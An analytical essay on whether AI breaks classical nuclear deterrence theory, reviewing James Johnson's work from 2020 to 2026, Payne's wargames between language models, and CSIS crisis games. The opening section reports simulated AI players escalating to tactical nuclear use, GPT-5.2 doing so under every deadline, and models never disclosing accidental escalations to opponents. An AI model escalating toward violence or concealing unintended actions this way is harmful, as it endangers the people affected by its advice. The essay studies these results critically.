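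The models' insight did not make deterrence work. When a model used tactical nuclear weapons or went further, its opponent de-escalated in only 4 of 28 cases, or 14%. Payne's main text gives 18% for the same threshold, so the exact rate is uncertain but low. In a broader count that includes nuclear threats and alerts, opponents de-escalated in response to 25% of 268 actions.

Accidents came closest to what Johnson fears. In 18 of the 21 games, the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one at least once and told only that model. No model told its opponent that the escalation was unintended, and opponents treated it as deliberate aggression. People also mistake accidents for aggression, so taking people out of the decision would not necessarily remove the error.

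Time pressure also changed how GPT-5.2 played. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. A military that tested such a system only in calm conditions could badly misjudge how it would behave in a crisis.

The game's rules probably account for some of this aggression. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and territory usually decided the winner. Players in one scenario were told that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate". No model chose any of the eight available concessions, but the models had little reason to under these rules. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings statistically, and that newer models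 may behave differently.

A more basic objection is that we can learn little about crises between people from games between models. Payne himself notes that intense fear influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may have no equivalent. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 107 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and could not properly account for differences between opponents. This supports the objection, since the models were poor stand-ins for people, and it is also a reason to be careful about using them as advisers.

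Payne says that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. Rival leaders are more likely to each take advice from a different model, but his games leave out the leaders. Crisis games reported in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* suggest that not knowing how a rival's algorithms work makes escalation more likely only once the two sides are already fighting below the nuclear threshold.

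### Pledges of human control

Governments could rule out the most extreme form of automation by promising that a person will always decide on nuclear use. As of January 2026, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France had all made some level of public commitment to keep human control over nuclear weapons. Russia, which inherited Perimeter, had not.

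Such a promise would still allow heavy reliance on machines. Perimeter might well have complied with it, since an official in a bunker made the final decision. A leader who approves whatever the warning system recommends would also comply. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, addresses this uncritical approval more directly. As Kahn and colleagues note, it calls for states to train the people who use military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers military AI in general, but a nuclear pledge could usefully include the same requirement.

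It would be hard to verify that a state has kept a promise not to automate its nuclear forces. A government that struggles to prove it has automated them would also struggle to prove that it hasn't. It could keep people in control in peacetime and switch on an automated system in a crisis, when its rivals would have little time to find out.

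## Whether the older theory fails, and how Johnson's view developed

Governments may well keep their promises to leave nuclear decisions to people, and Johnson expects people to go on making them. It isn't obvious, then, why a theory about people should stop working. His reasoning in 2020 runs roughly like this:

1. Classical deterrence theory assumes rational human leaders who weigh costs and read each other's signals.
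2. AI adds non-human agents, speeds up events and gives advice whose reasoning people can't fully follow.
3. Decisions in a crisis therefore stop being the work of rational people reading each other.
4. So classical theory no longer applies.

The first two steps are fair and the third may be partly true. The fourth is less clear, because a theory can fail to "apply" in several ways. Suppose China moves its missile launchers to show resolve, and American software reports preparations for an attack. A cautious analyst would conclude that deterrence has become less reliable, which classical theory already predicts when one side misunderstands the other's signal. A more ambitious analyst would add new variables to the theory, such as how each side's software interprets troop movements and how many minutes it leaves leaders to telephone each other. Threats, costs and credibility would still explain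 most of what happened.

Johnson's abstract goes further, implying that the theory must be replaced. To show that, he would need evidence that threats, costs and credibility no longer explain much about how states behave, even with the new variables included. His case would be stronger, for example, if raising the costs of an attack no longer made states with AI advisers less likely to attack.

Machines do not obviously make deterrence less rational. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) contrasts human judgement, with its moral and emotional side, with the "rule-driven rationality" of algorithms. A program that compares expected gains and losses looks more like the actor in early game theory than a frightened president does. But the program may have the wrong goals or be unable to tell a warning from an attack, whereas early game theorists assumed that the actor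 had the right goals and could tell the two apart.

### What the 2020 article itself assumes

Much of *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* counts against replacing the older theory. Johnson expects strategic decision-making to remain "a fundamentally human endeavour" for the foreseeable future. He also writes that the human factor has so far mattered more than technology for strategic stability, and that wars ultimately come from politics and the breakdown of human bargaining. AI is one tool that can influence how wars escalate. If he is right, a theory of human bargaining still covers the main cause of war.

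Johnson also accepts, as the theory does, that rational actors can fail to deter each other, and most of his examples are failures that the theory can explain. In one, an AI cyber tool secretly compromises a rival's nuclear weapons. One or both sides then misjudge how well they could retaliate, and take more risks. He calls this a case of "asymmetric information", which is a standard explanation of how rational states end up at war.

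Johnson also uses older authors' ideas to explain the new dangers. He uses Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack to explain why a state with exposed missiles might fire first. He takes from Jervis the point that leaders fail to see how threatening their own precautions look. He discusses automated retaliation using the work of Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist who popularised the "escalation ladder". A state that automated its forces but couldn't tell its adversary it had done so would, in Kahn's phrase, be playing chicken "drunk, blind, and without a steering wheel".

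Relying on Jervis is the least awkward of the three for Johnson, since Jervis criticized the early models, but Schelling and Kahn are classical deterrence theorists. Using a theory's terms to describe how it breaks down need not be inconsistent, and Johnson does this when he suggests that AI could remove rungs from Kahn's escalation ladder. But elsewhere he uses the older ideas to make predictions. Without Schelling, he would have little reason to expect better surveillance to provoke a first strike. The article also doesn't set out a new theory whose predictions could be compared with those of the old one.

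### Human decisions on machine terms

Johnson's best reply starts from his remark that supporting software may influence nuclear decisions without commanders noticing. People may still decide, but on information that machines have selected and in the time that machines leave them. A president might have six minutes to decide and a screen showing one high-confidence assessment. That president would formally be in charge but would not be the leader classical theory describes, because software would already have interpreted the adversary's signals and there would be no time to ask what else they might mean.

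Johnson illustrates how machines change the pace of fighting with a simulated dogfight that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in August 2020. An AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot, partly by flying straight at its opponent and not letting up until the last possible moment. If one side's forces fight like this, the other side has to respond at the same speed or lose. A nuclear crisis is very different from a dogfight, but commanders in a conventional war that might turn nuclear could face the same pressure.

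This reply defeats the view that nothing changes as long as a person gives the order, but it doesn't show that the older theory must be replaced. Leaders have always depended on radar operators, intelligence services and staff who decide what reaches them and when. Johnson notes in an essay for the Modern War Institute that the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack during the Cuban missile crisis. Deterrence theorists treated such errors as ways deterrence could go wrong, and mostly kept the theory. AI may make these errors faster, more frequent or harder to spot, which is a good reason to include the quality of machine advice and the time available in the theory. Deciding whether to abandon the theory would take evidence of how large those effects are.

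### The CSIS crisis games

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington complained that nobody had properly tested the claims about AI and escalation. Writers had relied on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames, so CSIS ran its own experiment in early 2023. Its complaint is a fair criticism of Johnson's article.

The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They all advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, was in a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group learned how far Purple had built AI into its military and government. The players didn't know that CSIS had scripted Purple to escalate in every round.

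In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 covering diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure. The two groups did not differ significantly in the kind or forcefulness of the responses they chose. In both, more than 60% of players combined several kinds, and nobody relied on military options alone. There were hints of a difference in style, with players who knew about Purple's AI choosing the mildest signals ten times, against four in the other group. Medium-strength moves to test Purple made up 60% of choices among players who didn't know about the AI, against 36% among those who did.

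Purple then attacked an Orange airfield and naval base, killing four Green advisers. Players had to choose a military response and the part of Purple's military network it should hit: sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or the weapons themselves. Again the groups' choices did not differ significantly, although the uninformed group leaned towards the weapons. The informed group talked about slowing Purple's decision systems to give people a chance to respond. Some uninformed players worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working from old data, making bad advice worse.

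The one significant difference came in the third round, after Purple had struck airfields, ports, early-warning radars and satellites and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Informed players chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out, while uninformed players chose heavier conventional strikes, hoping to force an end to the fighting. The groups' estimates of the nuclear risk did not differ significantly in either of the last two rounds.

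CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, but the games provide far too little evidence for this. With about 15 people in each group, a standard test can reliably detect only very large differences. If half of one group chose a certain option, for instance, more than nine in ten of the other group would have to choose it for the test to reliably detect the difference. The players also discussed the crisis with their group, so their answers were not fully independent. The positive result is also shaky because CSIS reports at least six comparisons. If AI knowledge made no difference, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one "significant" result about a quarter of the time.

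The main problem, which more players would not fix, is that the games varied what people knew about a rival's AI, not whether the rival had it. Without an AI-free crisis, there was nothing to compare the results with, and CSIS itself suggests adding one in future. People made all of Green's decisions, with time to discuss them, and Purple's were scripted, so no machine could misread a signal or rush anyone. The games provide almost no evidence about the non-human agents, speed and opacity that Johnson says break the theory.

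They do offer a little evidence on the milder conclusions. If the third-round difference is real, players escalated because they didn't know what their rival could do. Classical theorists would recognise this cause of escalation, and would only have to add AI to the capabilities that a state can be uncertain about.

### Catalytic war and *AI and the Bomb*

Johnson next revived the idea of catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party provokes a nuclear war between two other states. He made the argument in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* and summarised it for the Modern War Institute. During the Cold War, people feared that a small nuclear power might deliberately set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other. Johnson argues that the third party no longer needs nuclear weapons. In one of his scenarios, State A hires hackers to make a deepfake video of State B's generals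 plotting to attack State C, and leaks it into State C's AI-assisted intelligence system. State C strikes first, and State B, afraid of losing its leadership, escalates.

Johnson can draw on a real incident from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The minister believed the report even though it was crude and needed no AI, but the incident led only to his tweet and an Israeli denial. For the deepfake to start a war, intelligence officers, diplomats and leaders on both sides would all have to miss or ignore the chance to check. Johnson admits that technical checks or a private message between governments might expose such a trick. The theory holds up quite well with this addition, because the deceived states still attack out of fear of being attacked.

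Johnson's later statement closest to the 2020 claim is in his book *AI and the Bomb*, published in May 2023. He writes that with so much complex and manipulated information about, "rationality-based deterrence logic appears an increasingly untenable proposition". Even this is softer than "not applicable". The book also introduces an "AI-security dilemma". In an ordinary security dilemma, one state's defensive preparations make other states feel less safe. According to *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of the book in Arms Control Today, Johnson thinks AI makes this worse because breakthroughs may come so fast that states rush to be first, civilian technology such as commercial satellites may have hidden military uses, and private companies that governments don't control drive much of the development.

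The reviewer calls Johnson's book the most important about preventing nuclear war in recent years and agrees that old assumptions about rationality may become much less useful. The reviewer mainly praises Johnson's warning about the danger and doesn't consider whether the older theory could accommodate his points. The reviewer also notes that Johnson uses "AI" as shorthand for a group of technologies that includes cyberspace, space systems, GPS and 3D printing. The reviewer sees this as common practice, but it makes the argument about theory harder to assess, because if deterrence became less stable, we could not tell whether AI or something else in the group was responsible.

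Four months after the book appeared, Johnson was more conciliatory in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*. He wrote that psychological models do not necessarily contradict the classical rational ones and can "inform and build on" them. The desire for revenge, for example, explains why a classical threat works, because it gives the leaders of a ruined country a motive to retaliate even when they have nothing to gain, and an attacker knows this. Johnson also acknowledged that his arguments, like Schelling's, were "mostly deductive" because there is so little evidence on nuclear escalation.

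### The stability–instability paradox

By 2024 Johnson was working largely within the older theory. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, returns to an idea that the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in the 1960s. If two states are both sure that all-out nuclear war would destroy them, they may feel safe starting smaller fights. Johnson's example, in the University of Aberdeen's *Dr James Johnson revisits stability-instability paradox in newly published article*, is the Kargil War of 1999. Pakistan sent troops and militants into Indian territory a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, assuming that India would not dare respond too strongly. India retook the territory and the war stayed local.

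Johnson accepts the paradox as "theoretically sound" but argues about how to interpret it. The usual "red-line" view is that fear of nuclear war reliably limits small conflicts. He prefers the "brinkmanship" view that every such conflict carries some risk of nuclear war that nobody can remove. Kargil fits either view, since the risk could have been real even though nuclear war didn't follow. Johnson relies mainly on Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state can't credibly threaten suicide but can let a crisis become dangerous enough that events may get out of hand.

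He also borrows Jervis's analogy that better brakes would not make the game of chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster to frighten each other as much as before. Johnson expects the same of AI in nuclear command systems, where any gain in safety would lead both sides to take more risks. This prediction comes directly from the theory he had called inapplicable four years earlier. The hypothesis behind his first scenario is that AI "amplifies existing threat pathways", and he remarks that technology usually turns out less revolutionary than people expected.

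In that scenario, set in 2030, a Taiwanese patrol boat sinks a Chinese uncrewed vessel at 06:30. By 07:50 China's leaders, relying on an AI adviser, have authorised conventional strikes on American forces, and five minutes later the American system recommends a limited nuclear response. Leaders approve the major steps, so the story illustrates well the reply about human decisions on machine terms, but it isn't evidence for that reply because Johnson chose how fast events move. When Johnson (2025) retells the story in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, the same collision takes up to 48 hours to lead to a nuclear exchange. Johnson says that his scenarios are not predictions and concedes that the method produces hypotheses nobody can disprove. Yet he also says that the 2024 article "finds support" for the brinkmanship view, which it can't do with stories whose endings he chose.

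The 2025 paper is a policy note for an international commission on military AI that the Dutch government set up. In it, Johnson argues that AI has intensified the paradox. He recommends requiring several people to confirm any high-stakes military action, ensuring that operators can interpret their systems' outputs, and using arms control to restrict fully autonomous systems in nuclear operations. Most of these measures would help restore the conditions classical theory assumes, in which leaders have time to think and can understand what they see. In a footnote, he refers readers to Andrew Futter and Benjamin Zala for a counterpoint to the "widely held thesis" that AI-enabled weapons are necessarily destabilising.

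### Synthetic foresight

Johnson (2026), in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, turns to generative AI, which can produce detailed simulations of what an adversary intends and how a crisis might unfold. He calls these simulations "synthetic foresight" and sees three connected risks. Leaders who keep seeing unlikely routes to nuclear war may come to think of them as normal. A model may present a guess about an adversary's intentions as certain. And the forecasts may change how both sides behave, and so help cause the escalation they predict.

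He shows how this could happen in a scenario set in 2028, which he wrote with the help of language models. An American system estimates an 82% chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa. The United States raises its alert level and disperses its aircraft. China's system classifies these moves as preparation for an American attack, which it rates 91% likely, and China readies its missile brigades. The American system then raises its estimate to 95%, because the actions prompted by each forecast become evidence for the next.

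This is Schelling's reciprocal fear with percentages attached, but the percentages change why leaders misjudge each other. In the older accounts they have too little information, whereas here they have plenty, much of it invented by a machine and more persuasive than it should be. Johnson is also more careful than he was in 2020. He writes that these dangers are not inevitable and that AI could encourage restraint under the right conditions. He cites a 2024 exercise on a Taiwan crisis, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, in which leaders slowed down to examine the reasoning behind AI advice. He worries that such delays could raise tensions, but they are hard to reconcile with the assumption that AI always leaves leaders less time.

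The 2026 argument is easier to test than the paradigm-shift argument. Researchers could give experienced officials the same intelligence with and without an AI-generated forecast, and see whether the forecast makes them escalate. Johnson proposes wargames between people and AI systems for this purpose.

From 2020 to 2026, Johnson weakened his claim about classical theory even as he added to his list of dangers. He still maintains in 2026 that AI could destabilise deterrence in ways traditional theory did not anticipate, but this is a much weaker claim than saying the theory no longer applies. Some of the change may come from his choice of subject, since an article about Snyder's paradox has to take Snyder seriously. He doesn't present it as a change of mind, and he doesn't withdraw his 2020 claim in either the 2024 article or the 2025 note.
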